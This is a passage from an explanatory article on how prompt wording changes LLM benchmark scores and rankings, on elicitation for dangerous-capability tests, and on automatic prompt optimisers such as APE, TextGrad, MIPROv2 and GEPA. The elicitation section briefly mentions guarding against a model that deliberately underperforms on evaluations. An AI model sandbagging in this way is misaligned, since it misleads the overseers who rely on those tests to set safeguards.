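Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

CPS = Sat × MaxP.

In the example, A's saturation is 1 − (0.82 − 0.70) = 0.88 and its CPS is 0.72. B's saturation is 0.985 and its CPS is 0.75, so B ranks higher. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend MaxP to developers who will build one instruction into a product, AvgP to companies presenting a new model, and CPS to someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many tasks. A drawback of CPS is that models with very different results can get the same score. A model that scores 75% under every instruction gets 0.75, and so does one with a best score of 90% and an average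 of 73%.

The choice of metric changed the order of the models on most tasks. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first on MaxP, the score with a model's best instruction, at 0.74, but their averages across instructions (AvgP) were 0.17 and 0.15. Models built on Meta's LLaMA scored about as well as those built on Google's T5 when each had its best instruction, but had lower averages. On the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three under either MaxP or AvgP.

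The OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo and three older ones) showed the same pattern on LMENTRY. Running every paraphrase on every question would have cost too much, so Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average by drawing a random paraphrase for each question, and looked for the best by dropping weak candidates after 10 and 20 questions. The original instruction scored higher than the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. The model ranking under the original instruction matched the average ranking on five of the ten tasks and the best-instruction ranking on four.

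Later researchers have confirmed that wording can change how models rank, but they dispute how much. For the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly. Such rigid marking accounted for much of the sensitivity to wording that Hua and colleagues examined. Using a language model as the marker doesn't fully remove the problem, because the marker has a prompt too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five rewordings of the marker's prompt gave very different rankings of four models on SQuAD v2, a reading test (the average tau was 0.18). The rankings did not change on MT-Bench, which tests conversation.

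*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, reports the most reassuring figures. Across 15 models, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the strongest and weakest models. Some models still moved by up to seven places in the ranking, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones under every prompt. The choice between the four quantities therefore matters most when models have similar scores.

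### One fixed instruction

Using one fixed instruction takes little compute, and anyone can repeat the test if the evaluator publishes the text. Mizrahi and colleagues complained that the developers of GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA had not published their instructions. A fixed instruction also lets an evaluator check whether a model has changed between two dates, because the rest of the test stays the same.

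But the same instruction can favour one model over another. In the example, instructions 1 and 2 favour A while 3 and 4 favour B, so the choice of instruction decides which model wins. This also happens in real benchmarks. Under LMENTRY's original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average over the paraphrases on seven of the ten tasks. On one of the same tasks, Flan-T5-XL scored more than two standard deviations below its own average.

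Sometimes the bias has an obvious source. Evaluation software often puts English labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" around questions in other languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared small English and Spanish models on school science questions and found a 5.3-point gap with the English labels. Switching to "Pregunta:" and "Respuesta:" for the Spanish model closed much of the gap.

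Whoever writes a fixed instruction can also strongly influence how models rank. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts per task. Choosing among these prompts could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the benchmark's default prompt.

### The average, and the pool behind it

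The average is the expected score for a wording drawn at random from the pool. It is a natural summary for people who type a request without testing it first, provided the wordings in the pool resemble what they type.

The average also depends on which instructions the evaluator includes in the pool. Without instructions 3 and 4, A would have averaged 81 to B's 75.5. Suppose a share w of users write something like instructions 1 and 2, and the rest write something like 3 and 4. A then averages 81w + 59(1 − w) and B averages 75.5w + 73.5(1 − w), so A is ahead when w is above 72.5%. An evaluator who knows nothing about how people write can't tell which model will serve them better.

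The average can also lower a model's score because of prompts that nobody would keep using. The LLaMA-based models did badly on AvgP because many paraphrases left them with almost no correct answers, and a developer who saw a score of 3% would change the instruction at once. Faulty paraphrases don't explain the low scores, because removing them barely changed the rankings. When Mizrahi and colleagues compared the rankings before and after the removal, tau averaged about 0.95 or higher for every metric, excluding one task with a suspected scoring error.

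A pool of prompts can also be too easy. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o's paraphrases hurt performance less than typos did. Romanou and colleagues suggest this is because a language model may rewrite a question in standard wording that is easier for other models. If so, an average over machine-written paraphrases will overstate how well a model performs for users who write carelessly. A larger pool of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Hua and colleagues got much the same results on ARC-Challenge from 12 templates as from more than 100.

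Even a good average leaves out how a model's successes are spread over the questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, kept the instruction fixed and reworded the questions, usually in seven to ten ways. For each question q they computed A_q, the share of wordings that the model answered correctly, and from it two scores for a user who makes k attempts with different wordings:

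Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A_q)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average over questions of (A_q)ᵏ.

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. One model might always answer the same half of the questions correctly and always miss the rest, while another answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both average 50%. With five attempts, the first model scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

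Real models differ less than that, but some pairs still differ a lot. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had MMLU averages within 0.1 points of each other, but the older model was 10.0 points better on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points worse on Access@5. Among 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, a different model led on each measure in 53%. Some of this follows from the algebra. With two attempts, Access and Reliable always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, a model that is better on one measure must be worse on the other. Only 11 of the 118 pairs differed by more than 2 points in opposite directions on the two measures.

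Faghih and colleagues also checked that their results reflected more than random variation in the replies. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two replies by Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Testing one wording five times therefore makes a model look more dependable than it will be for people who use different wordings.

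### The worst score

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for reporting the worst score, since ordinary users can't be expected to find good prompts and usually have no labelled examples to test them on. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small set of everyday ones, and people corrected them by hand. The score is a win rate, meaning the estimated chance that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the marker, prefers the model's reply to one of its own. Two of the seven models they tested scored as follows:

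| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |

The larger Llama model ranks first by its score with the original wording and, very narrowly, by worst score, while the Gemma model ranks first by average score and by best score.

These worst and best scores are more extreme than the ones defined at the start of this section because Cao and colleagues picked the worst or best wording separately for each request and then averaged. Suppose a test has two questions and two wordings, and a model gets only the first question right under one wording and only the second right under the other. Each wording scores 50%, so the worst and best wordings both score 50%. Picking the wording separately for each question gives a worst score of 0% and a best score of 100%. This method suits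 a user with a single request, who doesn't benefit from a wording that works well on other people's requests. But luck affects the scores heavily. A model that guessed at random among four options would get at least one of eleven independent tries right 96% of the time, and would almost never get all eleven right.

An evaluator can't save effort by preparing a standard list of bad prompts. Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were the worst for all seven models, and neither perplexity nor the models' hidden states predicted which wording would fail.

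Taking the minimum over whole instructions is less extreme, but it still depends on the size of the pool, because adding an instruction can lower the minimum but never raise it. A single absurd instruction can greatly reduce a model's reported score. The minimum also doesn't guarantee a lower limit on performance, since an untried wording may do worse. Where failure has serious consequences, a low percentile such as the fifth is more stable than the minimum, and researchers can estimate it without running every prompt on every question.

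Readers should also check what a paper means by "minimum". *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark that adopted Mizrahi and colleagues' metrics, defines minimum performance as the lowest score that any model gets with a given prompt. This doesn't show how low one model's score can fall when the prompt changes.

### The best score

A developer who builds one instruction into a product has little reason to care how the model performs with the others, because the product won't use them. In the example, the developer should buy A and use instruction 1.

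The objections are mostly practical. The best measured score benefits from luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen instruction on new questions. It also rises with effort, so a best score from 240 instructions isn't comparable with a best score from four. Nor are the two "best" scores a company can report after tuning its own model's prompt for a month and a rival's for an afternoon. The developer also has to be willing to tune again when the model changes. A developer who won't may be better off with B, because a poor choice from this pool lowers B's score by at most 3 points but can lower A's by 24.

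### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

Some tests measure abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. If the score understates the model's ability, a company may release the model without enough safeguards. Suppose A's four scores came from such a test and its developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 80%. The average of 70% would not trigger those safeguards, although anyone who found instruction 1 would get 82%. The International Network recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and for a dangerous ability the worst case is the highest score.

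Elicitation is evaluators' term for bringing out what a model can do. It includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it compute for longer, training it further, and keeping the best of several answers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

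However hard evaluators try, the best true score in their pool is only a lower bound:

max over P of S(m, d, p) ≤ max over all prompts of S(m, d, p).

A high score shows that the model has the ability, once confirmed on new questions, but a model with a low score may still have an ability that these prompts didn't bring out. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating the results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin when making decisions.

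Official guidance now covers how hard evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities, but it doesn't set a number of prompts. The most demanding text is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Companies that sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk of underestimating a model. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do and how the companies expect people to use the model, including its tools. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and evaluation teams must have the staff and computing budget to repeat runs and to fix bugs or refusals that lower the score.

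Signing the code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could start enforcing the act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published reports with the code's requirement. One entry lists flexible limits on text length in cyberattack tests and, for some weapons tests, success within five attempts, so the reported effort goes well beyond the wording of prompts.

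The International Network's more practical guidance, from July 2026, allows evaluators to revise prompts by hand or with a prompt optimiser, but says they should record every change and its effect, including the settings they discarded. It calls tuning on the test set "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the test and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a 100-question test, a final score near 70% would then have a standard error of 8 to 10 points, which is too imprecise to tell whether a model has crossed an 80% threshold. The guidance does note, though, that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

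Much of this builds on draft voluntary guidance for automated benchmarks in general from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

None of these documents says when to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a target similar to the EU's, the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It says some further improvement will always be possible and calls the right amount of effort an open question. It would be more cautious to try harder than any attacker, but the paper says the extra effort would be better used on other safety work.

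One partial answer is to report a score for each level of effort. The AI Security Institute already uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing power. In the example, an attacker who picks one of A's four instructions at random can expect a score of 70, one who tries two and can tell which works better can expect about 78, and one who tries all four gets 82. A developer worried only about unskilled misuse would look at the score of 70, but would need good reason to think that nobody will share instruction 1 online.

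## Generating instructions and searching for better ones automatically

A tuned score depends on someone coming up with instructions worth testing. People can write them by hand or leave the work to a prompt optimiser. Most optimisers run the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate instructions, or whole prompts.
2. Run the model with each candidate on labelled examples and score its answers.
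3. Keep the candidates that score well and, in most methods, use the results to write new ones.
4. Stop after a set number of rounds or when the budget runs out, and return the candidate with the highest score.

In the loop, a task model answers the questions and a proposer model writes the candidate instructions. The same language model can do both, but the proposer is often a stronger model.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes two difficulties for prompt optimisers. First, there are too many possible wordings to try at random, so the optimiser has to propose good ones. Second, many applications call a model several times with different prompts, for example once to write a search query and once to answer from the results. If the final answer is wrong, the optimiser has to work out which prompt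 to change.

Four well-known methods handle these difficulties differently:

| Method | Labelled examples it needs | What guides the proposer | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | A few to infer from, more for scoring | Inputs with their correct outputs | One instruction |
| TextGrad | Small batches, plus a selection set | Written criticism of the answers | One revised instruction |
| MIPROv2 | Often hundreds | A summary of the data and some solved examples | An instruction and demonstrations for each step |
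| GEPA | One group for feedback, another for selection | Records of attempts, with written feedback | An instruction for each step |

### APE: inferring an instruction from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* presents APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a method that can start without any instruction. The proposer receives a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as "cat" with "cats" and "box" with "boxes", and generates a likely instruction for producing those outputs. By default, it repeats this until there are 50 candidates.

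The task model then tries every candidate on a small batch of labelled examples. APE drops the weak candidates, tests the others on a fresh batch, and repeats until only a few are left. It scores those on all the training examples and returns the best. The score can be the share of correct answers or the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The share of correct answers better predicted accuracy on new questions.

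Accuracy rose with diminishing gains as the pool grew from 4 to 128 candidate instructions, and it matched that of human-written instructions at 64. APE can also use the proposer to generate variations on the best candidates, then score those. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction usually stayed about as good as before, so APE skips this step by default.

With OpenAI's InstructGPT, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks tested and on 17 of 21 harder ones. The human writers had not tested and revised their instructions against a score, as APE does, so "human-level" in the title is a fairly low standard.

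The paper also shows what can go wrong when a search has the wrong target. On TruthfulQA, some of the instructions that scored highest for truthfulness led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but gives the user no information.

### TextGrad: revising an instruction from written criticism

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) starts with an instruction that someone has already written and revises it using written criticism. The criticism takes the place of the gradient, the numerical signal used to adjust a model's weights during training, which gives the method its name. In the prompt experiments, GPT-3.5 answered the questions and the stronger GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the revisions.

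One of their tasks was counting objects. The starting instruction told the model to think step by step and to put its answer on the last line in a set format. With an invented question and invented scores, one round of revision could go like this:

1. The question lists two apples, a chair, three plums and a drum, and asks how many pieces of fruit there are. GPT-3.5 adds everything up and answers 7. The correct answer is 5.
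2. GPT-4o sees the reply and the correct answer, and writes that the reply counted things that are not fruit.
3. GPT-4o then sees the instruction together with this criticism. It suggests telling the model to list the items and check that each one belongs to the category.
4. In another call, GPT-4o rewrites the instruction to include the suggestion and keeps the answer format.
5. GPT-3.5 answers 100 questions from the selection set with each version. The old instruction gets 78 right and the new one 84, so the new one becomes the starting point for the next round. If it had got 77, TextGrad would have thrown it away.

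Each round actually used three questions, and the program combined the criticism of all three. After 12 rounds, the actual instruction for this task included "List each item and its quantity" and "Verify the relevance of each item to the context of the query".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with those of a search that kept the instruction unchanged and added eight demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

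| Task | Starting instruction | Eight demonstrations added | TextGrad instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Word sorting | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

Object counting was the only task on which TextGrad was clearly better than demonstrations. Its gain on word sorting was about three more correct answers on a 100-question test, which could easily be luck. On GSM8K, combining the TextGrad instruction with the demonstrations gave 82.1%, only one point more than either alone.

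### MIPROv2: searching over instructions and demonstrations together

MIPROv2 is a later version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced, and it works in three stages.

The program first collects demonstrations by running the application on training questions and keeping the attempts that end in a correct answer. For an application with several steps, each successful attempt provides a worked example of every step, even though the dataset contains only the final answers. The program then groups these examples into several alternative sets.

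The proposer then writes several instructions for each step, given a summary of the dataset, a description of the application and some of the successful attempts.

The last stage searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations. Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations already make 100 combinations for a single step, too many to test thoroughly. MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to predict which untested combinations are likely to score well. Its version divides the past trials into better and worse ones and favours choices that are more common in the better group. Each trial uses a small random batch of questions. Periodically, the program runs the combination with the highest average so far on the full training set. It returns the combination that scored highest on that full set.

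Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, with 500 training examples each and Llama 3 8B as the task model. Four of the tasks show how much the value of instructions and demonstrations can vary (test scores in per cent, averaged over five runs):

| Task | No optimisation | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
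| HotPotQA (questions that need two articles) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with special format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations usually helped more than rewritten instructions. The exception was the version of HotPotQA in which the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. An instruction can state all the rules of such a task, which are too many for a few examples to cover. A person still had to write the rules into the starting instruction, because the optimisers couldn't infer them all from the data.

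Guessing should get about half of a set of yes/no questions right, so the starting score of 26.8% on heart disease suggests that many answers were in the wrong format. Much of the 50-point gain from demonstrations may come from correcting the format.

### GEPA: reflecting on failures and keeping specialists

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written feedback with a different rule for choosing which prompt to revise. GEPA splits the labelled examples into a feedback group and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set. It then repeats these steps:

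1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Run it on a few examples from the feedback group, often three, and record everything the model wrote along the way.
3. Collect a score and written feedback for each attempt. For a programming task the feedback could be the compiler's error message.
4. Show the prompt, the attempts and the feedback to the proposer, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new instruction.
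5. Run the new instruction on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one there, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The rule for picking a candidate in step 1 is what mainly sets GEPA apart. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and the selection set has four questions:

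| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Candidate Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Candidate R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

GEPA finds which candidates have the top score on each question. P has the top score on three questions and Q on two, including question 4, which P gets wrong. GEPA drops R because P does at least as well on every question and better on some. It then picks P for revision with probability 3/5 and Q with probability 2/5, so later revisions can still use whatever makes Q work on question 4. A search that always revised the best candidate overall would only revise P.

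Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, changing only how the program picked candidates. Always revising the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points, keeping the best four raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. GEPA raised the HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 69.0, but the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, only from 47.8 to 52.7. For Qwen3 8B, GEPA ran the system between about 1,800 and 7,100 times per task, mostly to score candidate prompts on the selection set.

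GEPA prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved when tuning for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This seems to conflict with Chlenski and colleagues' finding that borrowed GEPA prompts slightly lowered accuracy on average. The starting prompts may explain the difference, since any model can use helpful information that the original prompt left out. About half of the 9 points came from HotpotQA, where the starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version added that the query should look for documents the first search had missed.

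### Comparisons with hand-written instructions

People who develop an optimiser usually choose the tasks and starting prompts they test it on. Comparisons by other researchers have been less favourable to automatic methods.

In 2023, Ajith and colleagues used their InstructEval suite to compare seven ways of choosing an instruction on 13 open models and nine tasks. Leaving the instruction out and using a generic one, such as "Complete the following task", needed no knowledge of the task. Two other methods used task-specific instructions without a search. These were carefully written instructions from the public collection PromptSource and ChatGPT paraphrases that stood in for what someone might write quickly. The three automatic methods were APE, picking the paraphrase with the lowest perplexity, and RLPrompt, which trains a small network to pick the words of a prompt one at a time and rewards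 it when the prompt works.

They scored each method by the percentage by which its accuracy was above or below the average of all the methods, then averaged these scores over the models. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the PromptSource instructions came first on six of the nine tasks, and no automatic method came first on any. With demonstrations, leaving out the instruction or using a generic one was best on five tasks, and an automatic method was best on two.

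These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models had 1 to 20 billion parameters and came from families such as OPT and the first LLaMA, which were much worse at following instructions than current models.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini, a more capable, though no longer recent, model. The model answered 200 test questions from each of six datasets and averaged 74.5% with the researchers' hand-written instructions. After an optimiser revised those instructions in up to three rounds of error analysis, using 100, 200 or 300 examples, the model averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%.

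Adding solved examples worked better. The highest average, 78.3%, came from giving the model the five examples most similar to each question, chosen from a collection of 300. The difference between the two best methods wasn't statistically significant on any dataset that had a single best method, though Krazius and colleagues didn't test the difference in averages. They also wrote their own optimiser, modelled on a published one whose code isn't public, so the result may not apply to GEPA or MIPROv2.

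### Why a search can fail on some tasks

An optimiser can only make progress if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, analyse this by asking why the measured scores of different prompts vary. Suppose N prompts have true scores p₁ to p_N, and the optimiser tests each on K equally difficult questions with M replies per question. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

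((N − 1)/N²) × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/(KM) + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average true score. The first part is noise from randomness in the replies, and the second part is real difference between the prompts. With two prompts whose true scores are 60% and 70%, the second part is 0.0025 and the first is 0.1125/(KM). The two are equal at 45 replies per prompt, so an optimiser that saw only 45 would be looking at as much noise as signal.

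Gao and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-4B, scores on training questions for IFBench differed between prompts much more than chance would explain. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the noise was larger than the differences between prompts. Accordingly, both GEPA and a search based on reinforcement learning raised scores on IFBench, but neither did on AIME. Agrawal and colleagues reported a 10-point gain on AIME for GPT-4.1 Mini, but on their 30-question test that is only three more correct answers.

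Adding more questions doesn't always solve the problem, because the best prompt varies from one AIME question to another. When the optimiser averages over many questions, these differences cancel out and all the prompts look about equally good. Gao and colleagues had more success training on just two AIME questions, chosen because scores on them varied most between prompts. The resulting prompt also improved scores on other reasoning tests.

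### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

The broadest recent comparison, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026), tested six optimisers on eight models. It used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for optimisation and the other 559 for testing. The model receives the position, whose turn it is and a list of the legal moves. Each puzzle takes one to five moves, and the model must get them all right. A program can check the answers exactly, which avoids most disputes about marking, although a reply in the wrong format still counts as wrong.

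Every search started from the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Where a method needed a separate proposer, it used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55% of the puzzles itself. Besides MIPROv2 and GEPA, the optimisers were:

- COPRO, which rewrites the instruction using only the scores of earlier versions.
- BootstrapFewShot, which adds demonstrations taken from puzzles that the model solved.
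- BootstrapRandomSearch, which tries many such sets of demonstrations and keeps the best.
- SIMBA, which compares successful and failed attempts and adds either a written rule or a successful attempt to the prompt.

Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser three times per model. For each model, the table shows the average percentage of test puzzles solved before optimisation and with the optimiser that did best.

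| Model | Before | Best average | Best optimiser | Change | Any significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | SIMBA | +0.1 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | GEPA | +2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | GEPA | +2.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | GEPA | +0.7 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | GEPA | +1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | SIMBA | +7.6 | Yes |
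| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | GEPA | −0.2 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | SIMBA | +0.8 | No |

The largest gain, 7.57 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, amounts to about 42 more puzzles. The gains for Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek are about 10 or 11 puzzles each. Four models had no significant gain from any optimiser. Two of these, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, wrote more than 1,500 tokens per move on average before any optimisation. This is consistent with instructions mattering less for models that already reason at length, but the other two, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered briefly and didn't gain either.

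The best optimiser depended on the model. GEPA raised the average for six of the eight models, more than any other method did, but it added less than one point to Flash Lite's average. BootstrapFewShot lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 8.5 points, more than any optimiser added to any model. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser found nothing better and returned the original prompt.

Optimisation also changed the ranking. Flash Lite started in third place, more than five points behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, and finished first when each model had its best prompt. Its final lead over Muse Spark was only 1.1 points, or about six puzzles, which is within the variation between runs.

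The significance tests are weaker evidence than they look. Lesort and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Judging by the results table, they made about 43 comparisons with the starting prompt, and at the 5% level about two of those would be significant by chance alone. They found 14, so chance can't explain them all, though it could explain one or two. All the runs also used the same 559 puzzles, so the tests show that a gain was repeatable on those puzzles but give little evidence of whether it would be as large on others.

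Lesort and colleagues then took one optimised prompt from each of seven of their eight models and ran it on the other seven models. They didn't take one from the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best prompt was the original. Of these 49 transfers, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. Jev's prompt improved the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. With it, DeepSeek scored 17.6%, higher than with any prompt optimised for DeepSeek itself. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

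These results probably overstate somewhat how well the prompts transfer, because the researchers chose each model's prompt by its score on the test set and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt whose demonstrations happened to suit those puzzles could do well on several models and still be less useful on new puzzles.

They also had three of the models play up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from standard openings. All three had improved significantly on puzzles, but the average quality of their moves in these games did not improve significantly. A prompt tuned on one task may do little for a related one, even when both seem to need the same skill.

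### Why an optimiser's prompt works

A prompt can raise a score by telling the model something useful about the task, by fixing the format of its answers, or by exploiting a quirk of the dataset. It isn't always clear from the prompt's text which of these happened. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that many of RLPrompt's best prompts were ungrammatical gibberish, yet models classified texts better with them than with hand-written prompts, and the prompts still worked on other models.

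Methods like TextGrad seem to raise scores because the critic identifies an error and the proposer corrects the instruction. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: the science questions of GPQA Diamond, puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with made-up operators.

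In one experiment, they gave the optimiser wrong answers to learn from. If the criticism worked like a gradient, this should have made the instruction worse and lowered accuracy on the test set, but they found no significant drop on any of the three datasets. Replacing the separate stages of criticism with a single request for a better prompt also made little difference, except on Web of Lies, where the full procedure did better when revisions were used without being checked first. On two of the datasets, Claude could improve the instruction without seeing any examples.

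Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short, and learns little from particular questions. With 30 runs per setup, they had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. They had only five runs, and a 12% chance of detecting one, in the setups that checked every revision on a selection set, as TextGrad does, so they could have missed a real drop there.

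They also removed, one at a time, the eight sections of a prompt that did unusually well on Web of Lies, and found that one section mattered most. It stated that these puzzles always have a definite answer, so the model should never settle for "unknown". This is false, because "unknown" is the correct answer to some of the puzzles. It still raised accuracy, because such puzzles are uncommon and the model answered "unknown" far too often. The section was added after the model acting as critic wrongly marked an "unknown" as a mistake. On a dataset with more unsolvable puzzles, the same section would probably have lowered the score.

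Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find the most harmful prompt that still described the task correctly. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in, so the drop largely reflects errors in answer format, not necessarily worse mathematical reasoning.

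Most of the largest gain in the chess study, SIMBA's on Flash Lite, can also be explained more simply, by the addition of solved examples. SIMBA can write rules based on a model's failures, but one of its three prompts for Flash Lite was just the original sentence and three solved positions. BootstrapFewShot, which only adds demonstrations, raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points, about 80% of SIMBA's gain. Anyone who wants to know why an optimised prompt works can remove its parts in turn, compare it with a few plain demonstrations, and count the unreadable answers before and after optimisation.

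### Manual, simple or automatic

Writing the instruction by hand makes most sense when someone knows rules that the examples don't show. That person can write them down in a few minutes, while an optimiser would need many examples to find them and may never do so. A hand-written instruction is also easier to defend, because its author can explain why each sentence is there. Writing by hand also suits tasks with few labelled examples, since choosing among candidate instructions on little data is unreliable.

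A good next step is a simple search, such as asking a model for about fifty instructions and testing them once, as APE does, or adding a few solved examples. The evidence for more elaborate revision is mixed. Repeated rounds added little in APE, a single rewriting request did about as well as staged criticism in most of Melcer and colleagues' tests, and plain demonstrations provided most of the largest gain in chess. But demonstrations make every later query longer. BootstrapFewShot's chess prompts were about 4,500 characters long, compared with 55 for the original instruction.

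A full optimiser is most worth using when an application uses several prompts, there are hundreds of labelled examples, and each failure comes with an informative message. GEPA's large gain on HotpotQA came from a system of this kind, which had started with very bare prompts. Optimisation need not be expensive, as the whole chess study cost about $800, or less than $6 per optimisation run. A careful user would still try more than one optimiser, keep the original prompt as a candidate, and expect a smaller gain on new examples.

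Gao and colleagues' analysis also suggests a quick test before any long search. The user can run about a dozen varied prompts on the same questions, with several replies to each. If scores vary no more between prompts than between repeated runs of a single prompt, searching over wordings is unlikely to raise them much, and it makes more sense to improve the demonstrations or use a different model.

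## Picking one instruction with few labelled examples

The obvious way to pick an instruction from a candidate pool is to keep the one that scores highest on the selection set. This works well with thousands of labelled examples, but with only 20, a mediocre instruction can easily score highest by luck.

Labelled examples take people's time and calls to the model cost money, so an evaluator can be short of either. Careful planning lets the evaluator learn more from a limited number of calls, but extra calls can't replace missing labels.

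### Choosing with five examples

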